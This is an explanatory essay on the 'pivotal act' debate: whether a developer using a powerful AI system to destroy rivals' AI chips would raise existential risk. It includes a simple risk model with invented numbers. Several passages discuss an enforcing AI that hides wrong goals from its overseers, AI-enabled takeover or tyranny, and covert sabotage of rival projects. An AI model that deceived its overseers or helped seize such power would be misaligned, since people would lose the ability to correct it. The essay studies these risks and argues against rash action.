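# Would using powerful AI to halt AI development raise existential risk?

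## What a pivotal act is and why some think one is needed

In debates about AI risk, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. Most people who use the term now mean using a very capable AI system to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term and argued in 2021 and 2022 that humanity would not survive advanced AI without such an act. Critics reply that attempting one, or even planning to, could make a catastrophe more likely.

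Suppose a company has built an AI system well ahead of any other. Its engineers believe the system does what they tell it to, and that it could design tools to find and disable, within days, the specialised chips that every other developer in the world uses to train and run AI. Several rival projects are about a year behind, and the company doubts all of them will be careful. It can use the tools or use its lead in some other way. The question is whether using the tools would raise or lower the total risk to humanity.

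Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, for example under a tyranny that nobody could remove. The company in the example may hold a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. Disabling their chips would be a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack answers a threat that the attacker thinks is imminent, such as an army massing at the border.

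### A guarded term

In *Pivotal act*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He labelled the term "guarded", meaning that readers should resist the temptation to stretch it. He worried that when someone shows that a research project matters less than its supporters hoped, the supporters will be tempted to argue that it is still relevant through some long chain of small effects.

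One of Yudkowsky's examples is a paper on driverless vehicles and unemployment among truck drivers. One could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Even if every link held, the paper would be only one of a great many influences on relations between states, and AI development would continue as before. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI system so tightly confined that it can output only machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. Such a system might advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research, but nobody has found a way to use those proofs to get the world out of danger.

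He compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe, and dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. One that slowed the dealing by 1% would be even further from pivotal. He does not say exactly where the line between these cases falls.

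Some of his candidate acts involve no attack on anyone. One is to enhance human intelligence until the best enhanced people are far smarter than anyone alive. Another is to use a limited AI system to scan the brains of, say, fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would then have about 27 years to work on alignment for every day that passed outside. They might still fail, but they would be working much faster than the rest of the world. He also lists preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, in the better case only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. He counts a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies only as a borderline case.

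"Pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI system that destroyed humanity would have caused a pivotal event. This made it awkward to discuss how hard a rescue would be, since destroying the world may be much easier than saving it. In November 2021, an editor revised the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement. The revision limited "pivotal act" to good events that drastically change the current situation, either by securing a good outcome or by making one far more likely. It called the bad events "existential catastrophes".

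The narrower definition did not last long. Raemon, in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), dates the original entry to 2015 but recalls hearing people discuss the idea only from 2020, and much more after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon suspects that most people picked up the meaning from context without reading the entry. They came to use the term for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if whoever causes it also has a way to use the time. A six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed within six years. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the alignment problem is solved. Another commenter would drop the term altogether, because it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and using it encourages people to favour heroic ones.

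Since then, people debating the idea have mostly used "pivotal act" to mean an act that stops others from building dangerous AI, and have often been vague about how long it would stop them.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument for a pivotal act starts from a low standard of safety. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks that developers using current techniques are not on course to achieve even that. The argument is therefore about what somebody must do next if, contrary to his expectation, they have got alignment roughly right.

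On his account, one unsafe project is enough for a catastrophe, so the world's safety depends on its least careful developer. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try. He also expects the number of developers to grow, because chips are everywhere, researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and the computing power needed to build AGI keeps falling. He roughly estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

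A single safe project does not by itself stop a careless developer from building dangerous AI. The project's system may be safe only because it is weak, which Yudkowsky compares to the safety of a sponge, or it may be powerful but used only for harmless work. In either case, he argues, the careless developer keeps working and catches up, perhaps six months later. His usual example of such a developer was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he regarded as dismissive of the danger.

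So someone has to stop the others, and there is limited time to do it. In a written discussion in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, Yudkowsky sketched a best case in which only a very few actors have AGI for between three months and two years. In that time, they would have to do something that keeps the world from being destroyed once many more actors have it. He argued that the act would need AI because, if people could do it without superintelligence, they could do it today, and he knew of no such act.

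The last step in the argument is that an AI system strong enough to perform a pivotal act would also be dangerous. Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal weak act" for a task that an AI system could perform while too weak to be dangerous, and that would still prevent anyone else from building a lethal one. In *AGI Ruin* he denies that any such task exists. He reasons that the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. An AI system that tips the balance must therefore find methods those people could not find themselves, and a system able to do that could also do great harm. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the properties that keep it from melting down. The people using the system also could not learn by trial and error, because others would notice a failed attempt to destroy the world's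 chips.

Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, which was to build an AI system that makes progress on the alignment problem faster than people can. Yudkowsky answered that this would be more dangerous than designing molecular machines, because the system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He would first want to carry out some other pivotal act, using a less demanding form of alignment. Ngo said that this was a crux for him. Yudkowsky was more receptive to AI systems that only prove theorems. He said that if anyone found a pivotal act that needed only proofs, it would immediately become the obvious research to pursue, though he still would not know how to build such a system safely.

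Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, reports in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that he had heard dozens of people argue from these premises that the first group to build and align AGI should use it to create weapons against the hardware of every other group. Some were joking, but at least a dozen were serious. Critch accepts that unaligned AGI could cause extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build it. But he opposes pivotal acts and rejects the conclusion that the first group should stop the others, because he expects even the intention to do so to cause fear and racing.

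### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips developers use to train and run most large AI models. In his conversation with Ngo, he called the act "melt all GPUs" and described releasing self-replicating microscopic machines into the open air that would seek out the chips and do nothing else.

He does not propose to do this, because machines that had to work all over the Earth, among countless unforeseen details, would be needlessly hard to align. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind but did not name it. He uses the example to convey how much power an actual pivotal act would take, and says it mildly overestimates that power. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether the method could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world, and says many proposals fail this test immediately.

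The example also has a political use. Every pivotal act that Yudkowsky knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people consider respectable to discuss. He therefore names one he does not favour, so that he can assure anyone outraged by it that he does not plan to carry it out. Critch later suggested that many institutions might together bring about an equally large change. In a comment on Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky replied that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that a vague proposal easily sounds milder than it is.

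Taken literally, the example does not meet the Arbital definition. As a commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* pointed out, the owners of the burnt chips would make new ones, so the act would also have to include a way to prevent that. The central passage of MIRI's later edition of *AGI Ruin* uses the phrase "pivotal use" of AI instead, though the reasoning is unchanged and "pivotal act" still appears elsewhere.

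### Force, surprise, acting alone and superhuman tools

A laboratory that secretly burned all GPUs would be using force, taking the world by surprise, acting alone and relying on tools that no human engineer could have built. An act can have some of these properties without the others, and an objection to one may not apply to the rest, though people debating pivotal acts often treat all four as inseparable.

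Critch counts as forcible any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking a competitor's computers and wrecking its hardware with tiny robots, even if nobody is hurt. It also includes flooding the media with machine-written campaigns to get a competitor shut down by legal means. Running fifty researchers as software, with their consent, would change the odds for everyone without using force in this sense.

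Critch's list of forcible methods also includes the open threat, in which a developer demonstrates a powerful weapon and bargains with its competitors to get them to close down. This involves force but no surprise, at least after the demonstration. The same would be true if a government announced a ban, a date and a penalty. Surprise can also occur without force, as when a laboratory builds its fast-running researchers in secret.

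Whether an actor is alone depends on who agrees to the act and who carries it out. Critch imagines an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process" if several states and companies each built and installed a part, even though the devices would destroy the same equipment. A laboratory backed by its own government, or an alliance acting against a state outside it, falls somewhere between an actor working alone and a treaty signed by all the main powers.

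The remaining property is superhuman enforcement, which means halting AI development with AI-made tools beyond anything that states now have. A state that bombed a rival's data centre without warning would be using force, by surprise and alone, but with weapons it already had. Critch thinks that humanity should develop pulse devices for emergencies, but objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build them. Yudkowsky's argument depends on superhuman tools because he believes that ordinary ones cannot stop every project for long enough. Superhuman tools carry a danger that bombs do not, because whoever uses them has to trust the AI system that designed them and may be wrong about what that system is trying to do.

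## The argument that surprise enforcement would raise total risk

The most direct argument that a pivotal act would increase existential risk comes from a writer who uses the name mesaoptimizer. In *My current theory of change to mitigate existential risk*, posted on the discussion website LessWrong on 21 May 2023, he compares two ways of delaying superintelligence to give alignment researchers more time. He thinks a pivotal act by a single actor would destroy so much trust that the parties competing to build superintelligence would race harder. If governments instead slowed AI research and investment, he expects this would gain a decade or two without the same side effects.

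When a commenter objected that a pivotal act need not be the work of a single actor, mesaoptimizer replied that he had superhuman enforcement in mind, because he believes that only extremely powerful tools would delay superintelligence by much. He found it hard to imagine agreement to use such tools within a single American intelligence agency, and harder still across the US government or between the United States and the European Union. He argued that the act would therefore blindside almost all the people and organisations that now influence the world's future, causing trust to collapse and conflict to grow. He concluded that total existential risk would probably rise, even if superintelligence arrived later.

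On 30 June 2023 he added a note to the post saying that he had noticed several errors in his reasoning and no longer endorsed it, though his main claims had not changed radically. He did not say what the errors were.

### From missing consent to greater risk

His only evidence that nobody would consent is that he finds consent hard to imagine. A better reason to expect an actor to go ahead without asking is that asking warns those who would refuse. Suppose the company in the earlier example tells ten governments that it can disable the world's AI chips, and asks for their permission. A government that means to refuse can then hide its chips, attack the company or try to seize the tool. So the more opposition the company expects, the more reason it has to keep quiet. It also needs less help from others if its tool is more powerful.

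Governments that came to fear AI as much as Yudkowsky does might still agree to measures they would reject today. The post itself relies on governments doing more than they had done so far, and mesaoptimizer regards the United States as the only country whose regulation of AI matters. But persuading the American government to restrain American companies is presumably easier than persuading it to attack everyone else's chips.

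An actor without other countries' consent could still warn them, but they would use the time to move their chips underground or strike first. The actor is therefore likely to announce its plans only if its tools would work against opponents who had prepared. Broad consent would not entirely remove the problem. If a hundred states agreed to use the tools and one large state refused, using them on its territory would be close to an act of war.

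The link between surprise and conflict is easier to believe. A government whose data centres all failed on the same morning would not know who was responsible, or whether its power stations and missile-warning systems would be next. Even if the company announced at once that it had targeted only the chips, the government could not quickly check this and would have little reason to believe its attacker. Its officials might think they had hours to use their weapons before losing them. Without a war, states would still have reason to suspect that any foreign AI project or inspection was cover for another attack, and would find it harder to cooperate on AI or anything else.

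The claim about racing is weaker. If surprise enforcement works, no rival has the chips to race. It can make a race worse only beforehand, if rivals suspect it is coming, or afterwards, if it fails or its effects wear off.

Finally, the argument holds only if the added conflict creates more existential risk than the delay removes. Most wars do not threaten humanity's survival. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that extinction is otherwise close to certain could accept a considerable chance of nuclear war in return for a few decades of delay, but someone who thinks ordinary AI development has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe could not. mesaoptimizer does not estimate the risk from either the conflict or AI development. Reasoning of this kind can show how a surprise attack might lead to war, and can catch steps that do not follow, but it cannot show how likely the war is, because that depends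 on how governments behave when frightened. The comparison also depends on how dangerous AI development would be if nobody stopped it.

### Whether a pivotal act has to be unilateral

The commenter who objected to mesaoptimizer's post thought that a conventional international moratorium would be a pivotal act if it helped. With the enforcement tools states have now, such a moratorium would probably not last until human researchers had solved the alignment problem, but AI-made tools might make it last. On this view, an agreed halt and a pivotal act are compatible, because the halt may need the same tools.

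The commenter imagined starting with AI systems built for particular tasks, which developers might make fairly safe long before they knew how to align a general superintelligence. Some of these systems could improve computer security and the monitoring of AI chips, making the moratorium harder to break. Others could advance biotechnology, so that countries lost less by observing the moratorium. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to align increasingly powerful task systems until they were ready for superintelligence. The one obvious danger point would come if machines became able to manufacture computing hardware in bulk from individual molecules. The commenter expected a bad outcome in that case unless strong controls on computing were already in place.

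The commenter argued that a moratorium could physically last as long as necessary because chips are hard to make. The obstacles are political, and they are the same ones that make any global moratorium unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson had worried that researchers might never make enough progress for such a moratorium to end, but the commenter thought it far too early to conclude that. mesaoptimizer partly shared Hanson's concern. He counted a permanent ban on superintelligence as an existential catastrophe because humanity would never achieve what it otherwise could.

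The commenter is right that superhuman tools do not have to come as a surprise. States could agree on a moratorium first and then adopt better ways of enforcing it one at a time, without suddenly destroying the world's chips. But mesaoptimizer had predicted that states would not agree to tools this powerful, so he continued to treat all such acts as unilateral. The commenter offered no evidence that states would agree.

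The two routes also probably need different tools. An AI system that helps inspectors find smuggled chips is much less powerful than one that destroys chips in countries that object. A moratorium that most states support can rely on police, customs officers and courts for the rest of the enforcement, so the less powerful system may be enough. An actor working alone has none of these and must use technology instead.

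### The cost of the intention

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (19 April 2022), Critch argues that planning a pivotal act causes problems years before anyone carries it out. He asks readers to imagine running an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, whether through sabotage, media campaigns or threats. It would have to hire people who accept, or at least tolerate, a very hostile attitude towards the rest of the world, and Critch expects this to damage the institution in several ways.

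The team's staff will distrust neighbouring institutions and find it hard to work with them in good faith, so those institutions will stop wanting to help. The staff will also come to distrust each other. As the team grows, its members no longer know each other well, people leave for other employers, and the feeling of "us against the world" is hard to keep up. When a new recruit expresses an opinion that sounds like an outsider's, colleagues may suspect that the recruit will turn against the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves. Critch thinks it would be hard to stop such a team from doing something rash that increased existential risk.

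Critch also expects other AI companies to learn of the plan, because employees move between companies. They would then see themselves in a winner-take-all contest, and would race to keep some control over the future and to put their own theories of AI safety into practice. They would also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. Critch expects desperate and frightened developers to take more risks.

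Amadori describes a similar pressure between states in *The Three Filters*. Competitors stop cutting corners on safety only when even the least careful of them finds the danger too great, and a state must weigh that danger against the prospect of total annihilation by an adversary. Amadori sees no reason to expect the competitors to stop at a reasonable point. A state that believed a rival was planning to disable its chips, and perhaps its defences, would presumably accept even more danger from its own AI.

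Critch treats the enforcement itself as a separate danger. An enormous attack on other people's property is frightening no matter who designs it, and the developers would also be trusting an AGI that might be deceiving them.

Carrying out the plan can do harm only if a developer builds a suitable AI system and uses it, but intending to carry it out does harm from the day the developer adopts the plan. That is true even if a rival builds such a system first, alignment fails, or the directors back out. If four companies adopted the same plan, all four would add to the fear, but at most one could succeed. Critch's objection is therefore harder to avoid than mesaoptimizer's. A plan that would reduce risk if somebody carried it out successfully may still increase risk overall, because most of the developers who adopt it will never do so.

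It is less clear how much harm the intention would do. Critch's predictions are about an imagined institution, and he was relieved to find that successful AI companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this philosophy. One commenter doubted that the intention would affect racing much, since companies already had more than enough reasons to race. Amadori's account partly supports that doubt, because the fear he describes can arise without anyone planning a pivotal act. But fear of physical attack by a competitor would be newer to an AI company than fear of losing the race.

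Another commenter agreed that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but suggested a norm that good people who happen to end up with an AI system that could stop all the others should use it. The commenter argued that bad people would take the opportunity with or without the norm, and that good developers would have no reason to race each other because they should be just as happy for another good developer to take it. This works only if developers agree about who is good, and Critch expects them to race partly because each has its own ideas about how to make AI safe. Competitors would also struggle to distinguish a company that would merely take the opportunity from one working towards it.

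### Whether anyone else would act

Critch supports emergency shutdown devices for cases such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country that is building one unsafely, but he thinks it is a bad idea for AGI developers to plan to build the devices. In his view, supporters of pivotal acts wrongly assume that a developer has to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

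Several readers thought this was the real disagreement. One replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. In this commenter's view, people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they are worried about extinction and most organisations are not. Deciding that the United Nations should stop AI doesn't help them if they have no way to convince it. The commenter thought these people were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions with evidence, rather than guilty of a fallacy. The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive acts is harmful, and added that urging them on companies one has little influence over might be especially bad, since it does harm and is unlikely to achieve anything.

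The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave gain-of-function research as an example of institutions failing to respond. This research makes viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists had shown how frightening it could be, and there were plenty of ideas for regulating it, yet the world had not banned it. He thought a ban on AI would be harder, because people already understand plagues and because AI makes far more money. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first and then come back to discuss AI, which would be much more difficult. Critch admitted that, as an outside observer, he might bet the same way as Yudkowsky, but he did not think this was a reason to stop trying.

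Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing it with seeking international agreement. He thought a developer that aimed to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to carry out a pivotal act, even allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still ignoring the harm that the intention to act alone would do along the way. Neither supported his estimate with a calculation. Wentworth's comparison is also about the chance of carrying out the act, and a developer could carry it out and still leave the world in more danger from war or tyranny.

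Events soon gave Critch's side some support. Wentworth later wrote that he deserved to lose some credit as a forecaster, because the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI development over the previous year. He still did not expect a ban. In 2023, MIRI changed its strategy to focus more on policy. Policymakers had begun to discuss extinction from AI more often and more seriously after the release of ChatGPT, and MIRI now thought governments were more likely to pass meaningful regulations, though it expected public opinion would have to shift further first.

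A commenter framed the dispute more usefully as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build an aligned, godlike AI system in a basement would need no political support, while somebody who ruled the world could stop AI without any advanced technology. Neither is plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of each, and having less of one means needing more of the other. The commenter also pointed out that weaker and less general AI systems are easier to align and test. Political support therefore makes a halt safer as well as more legitimate, because it lets people use a weaker AI system. Critch liked the idea and said that he had considered writing about the trade-off between doing the most good alone and respecting other people's consent.

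The same commenter partly answered the complaint that institutions will not listen. A shock such as the COVID-19 pandemic can change politicians' priorities, even though it does not make them wiser. Someone who had already built vaccine factories, designed emergency trials and met the regulators would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. People who want a halt could prepare for a similar moment.

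The safe developer may also have alternatives to stopping everyone. One reader suggested that it could use its AI system to protect people, such as by developing vaccines against engineered viruses, and promise to shut down any AI system that tried to harm large numbers of people. Acting only after an attack would break far fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance. The reader later conceded that attackers often have the advantage, and that less cautious projects might overtake the safe one because it had spent time and money on safety. If, as Yudkowsky believes, a single hostile system could kill everyone before anybody responded, a promise to respond would offer little protection.

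A developer could also try persuasion first and keep force in reserve. One commenter described a group that builds a safe AGI, asks governments to stop all other projects, and stops them itself only if governments refuse and the danger keeps growing. Another replied that such a group might resort to force very early, since the decision would depend on its own judgment of the harm of waiting. Even the attempt at persuasion might not be peaceful. To make governments listen, the group might have to demonstrate something so powerful that it started an arms race, or use its AI system to influence them so heavily that it was secretly taking over the world. Other companies would fear a group with this plan almost as much as one that planned to use force from the start.

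### Analysis: weak tools and overwhelming tools

A tool that could destroy the world's AI chips but not protect its owner would leave its targets able to fight back, while one strong enough to prevent that would let its owner rule the world. This dilemma is an inference from the debate about Critch's post, and it holds only if no level of power in between is safe.

A company might use a tool that destroys nearly all AI chips but leaves armies, missiles and chip factories alone. One commenter predicted that every government would treat the company as an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would then replace the chips and resume AI development, but they would be more hostile to each other and more inclined to race. They might also fight over the company's AI system. Meanwhile, developers could try to run AI on ordinary processors, which are slower. To prevent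 that, the company would have to disable most of the world's computers, and many people would die as hospitals, power grids and food supplies failed.

To also stop anyone from retaliating or rebuilding, the commenter argued, the company's AI system would have to be able to defeat every army in the world, and the company would probably have to become the government, or take control of existing governments, to keep society from collapsing. War would become less likely because nobody could hope to win one. But the people who controlled the tool could impose whatever they liked. Even if they meant well, they might be wrong, or somebody worse might seize control from them, and nobody outside could remove a tyrant who held such a tool. The commenter also doubted that an AI system this general would be much easier to align than a full superintelligence, whereas supporters of pivotal acts had hoped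 that a more limited form of alignment would be enough.

Wentworth replied that the company might not need military power. An AI system could produce propaganda that kept governments from becoming hostile, or tiny machines that destroyed AI chips, were extremely hard to remove and did very little else. He offered these only as examples of what was possible. The machines are the more promising answer to the dilemma, because a tool that can only destroy chips is not much use to a tyrant. But the commenter expected people to design chips that the machines did not recognise. Other governments also could not know that the machines did nothing else, and they would know that an AI system able to design them could probably design something worse. The commenter thought that anyone with propaganda that could change every government's policy would already be running a world government.

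The company might also avoid frightening anyone by sabotaging its rivals' systems so subtly that they seemed to fail on their own, but this would work only while the sabotage stayed secret. The company would have to sabotage every new project, perhaps for decades, and each attempt would give somebody another chance to notice. A government that discovered the sabotage would have to wonder what else the company had done.

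The company could also share control of the tool among several states, so that none could use it alone. This would make tyranny less likely, but the company would need those states' consent and would have to give up much of its lead to get it. Critch saw a general danger in one actor trying to change the world on its own. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no AI system weak enough to be harmless could stop all the others, and treats it as a reason for humanity not to advocate unilateral acts. Shared control does not make the AI system safer, though. If the system has the wrong goals and has hidden them, several governments may fail to notice, just as one company would.

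## A calculation of when delay is worth the added danger

People who argue about pivotal acts rarely put numbers on the dangers they compare. This makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the act or about how dangerous AI would be without it. The simple model below separates the two questions. It does not come from the literature and its numbers are invented, so it shows only what follows from a given set of beliefs.

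### The model

Suppose again that a company can use an AI system to disable all its rivals' chips. Let *a* be the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI if nobody intervenes. Disabling the chips adds two dangers. The AI system has a chance *m* of causing an existential catastrophe, either because it has the wrong goals or because its owner uses it to set up a permanent tyranny. The resulting conflict has a chance *c* of causing one. The act works with probability *s*, in which case it removes a fraction *d* of the original AI risk. If it fails, rivals race harder and the original AI risk grows by a fraction *r*.

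AI risk is therefore *a*(1 − *d*) if the act works and *a*(1 + *r*) if it fails. Weighting these by their probabilities gives an expected AI risk of *a*[1 − *s*·*d* + (1 − *s*)·*r*]. Humanity has to survive the enforcing AI, the conflict and whatever AI risk remains. If the three dangers are independent, total risk with the act is:

1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*[1 − *s*·*d* + (1 − *s*)·*r*])

Let *m* be 10%, *c* 5%, *s* 60%, *d* 50% and *r* 20%. The act then reduces expected AI risk by 22%, but adds a 14.5% chance that the enforcing AI or the conflict causes a catastrophe. If *a* is 50%, total risk falls slightly, to about 48%. If *a* is 10%, total risk more than doubles, to about 21%. The act lowers total risk only if *a* is above about 44%.

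So two people can agree about what the act would do and still disagree about whether it is worth doing, because their estimates of AI risk differ. Those estimates vary enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that people in the industry trade personal guesses they call "p(doom)". In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. According to the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, not just AI, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, mentions its author's earlier estimate of 33% for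 extinction from AI alone. None of these estimates is high enough to justify the act in the example, even compared with doing nothing.

Someone with a high estimate of *a* may also need a high estimate of *m*. If catastrophe is likely because alignment is very hard, the company has probably failed to align its enforcing AI too. If *a* is 90%, the act reduces total risk to about 75% when *m* is 10%, but only to about 86% when *m* is 50%. With *m* at 50%, the act lowers total risk only if *a* is above about 83%, so Yudkowsky's willingness to accept almost a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people makes sense only if catastrophe is otherwise very likely. *a* can be high while *m* is low if most of the danger comes from careless developers and the company is much more careful than they are.

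### Comparing the act with a slower route

If there is a better option than doing nothing, the act should be compared with that option. Suppose governments try to slow AI development by negotiation and regulation, and that this works 30% of the time, half as often as the act. When it works, it removes the same 50% of AI risk. It needs no enforcing AI, has a 1% chance of leading to an existential conflict, and does not make anyone race harder if it fails. The table gives total risk under each option.

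| AI risk if nobody acts | Total risk with the act | Total risk with the slower route |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 48% | 43% |
| 77% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 75% | 77% |

The act is better than the slower route only if *a* is above about 77%. If *a* is between 44% and 77%, the act is better than doing nothing but worse than the slower route, so showing that it would reduce risk is not enough to justify it.

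A 30% chance of success may be too high for the slower route. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published a plan in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of the people who wrote the plan put the chance of it happening between 3% and 15%. If the slower route in the example worked only about 11% of the time, it would do no better than the act when *a* is 50%. But the comparison also favors the act, because it assumes that the company already has the tool.

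At *a* = 50%, negotiating first and keeping the tool in reserve would reduce total risk from 43% to just under 42% if the tool is certain to be available. If the tool has only a 10% chance of being available, the benefit shrinks to about 0.15 percentage points. Other governments may be less willing to negotiate if they learn of the backup plan. If that lowers the chance of a successful negotiation from 30% to 29.4%, it cancels this smaller benefit.

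### Planning an act that may never happen

The same reasoning applies to a developer that only plans the act. Critch suggests in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the harm from the intention alone might outweigh the act's benefit, and the model roughly indicates how large that harm would have to be.

Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of ever being able to act. At *a* = 50%, acting reduces total risk by about 2.2 percentage points, so the plan's expected benefit is about 0.2 points. In the other 90% of cases, the developer never acts, but its plan may still have frightened its rivals. If this raises AI risk in those cases from 50% to about 50.24%, it cancels the expected benefit.

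Nobody could measure such a small change, so a developer could not show that its plan would do less harm than this. If AI is more dangerous, the plan could do more harm before cancelling its benefit. At *a* = 90%, it would have to raise AI risk by about 1.7 percentage points. Critch's objection is therefore most persuasive to people who think the act would help only slightly, or that the developer is unlikely to be first.

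### How much time an act would buy

The share of AI risk that a successful act removes, *d*, depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with it. With the other numbers unchanged and *a* at 50%, the act is better than doing nothing only if *d* is above about 42%.

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under different plans. Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives a near-full-speed race a 25% chance. In such a race, it takes about a year to get from an AI system that can automate programming to one capable of taking over. If the United States sabotaged China's AI projects and spent the extra lead on safety, this period would last two or three years and the chance would be 50%. With a verified slowdown, it would last about six years and the chance would be 72%. By these estimates, sabotage would remove a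 third of the race's takeover risk, and a verified slowdown would remove nearly two thirds.

These estimates favour both options more than the invented numbers do. They cover good and bad attempts at each option, so they are closer to the combined effect of *s*, *d* and *r* than to *d* alone. They also leave out the risk of war, which the plan describes as high if the United States chooses sabotage. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures.

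His colleagues' figures differ a good deal. Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the plan, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the slowdown happens. A third author, Greenblatt, was more optimistic a year earlier. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he estimated a 7% risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and 75% with almost no effort on safety. Delay explains only part of the difference between his two figures, because the safer case also includes far more safety research. A company that destroyed its rivals' chips might gain ten years without gaining the researchers, money or cooperation.

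Burning all GPUs might not gain ten years either. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader thought that tight limits on computing power could often buy 15 to 30 years, even if researchers kept improving their algorithms. Another expected that researchers who were free to share ideas would eventually publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Those researchers would still have their knowledge after the GPUs were gone. A third reader thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case destroying chips would slow the research too. If that is wrong, whoever destroyed the chips would also have to restrict what scientists publish, or each discovery would shorten the delay.

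One reader wanted to use the delay to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to build. One of the scenario's authors replied that greatly raising the whole world's intelligence was almost impossible within 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. A more immediate use is alignment research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports slowing AI down but rejects the idea that safety researchers should therefore give up on technical work. Destroying every chip would hinder much of that work, because alignment researchers need chips to run experiments on AI systems.

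Even permanently stopping every rival might gain little time. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* describes a group of people who have enhanced their own intelligence and built a limited AI system that runs them as software. They have no outside competition and can work for as long as they like. They plan to use the time to check a popular design for a "sovereign" AI, which would reorganise the world. But the newest and most capable members discover that their latest enhancement has changed their values. The others could find out at any moment and vote to strip them of power, so the newest members want to launch the sovereign AI while they can still influence its details. They may be persuasive enough to get the others to agree.

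The group might then launch a design with a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. The post cites a well-known proposal to base an AI system's goals on the wishes of all humanity. For years, nobody noticed that the proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake. People who are good at making an AI system pursue a chosen goal may not be good at judging whether that goal is good.

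The post presents the story only to show that such a thing could happen, since each added detail makes it less likely. But the pressure to act before losing control could arise in many other ways. In a second example, ordinary voters control the limited AI system and need a two-thirds majority to launch a sovereign one. A slowly shrinking majority has a reason to launch its favoured design while it still has the votes. The company in the chip example would face similar pressure if its government were about to seize the tool. In the model, such a rushed launch means a lower *d*, however long the act holds back everyone else.

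### Whether a war would be an existential catastrophe

A war started by a pivotal act could kill hundreds of millions of people and still not count towards *c*, which covers only existential catastrophes.

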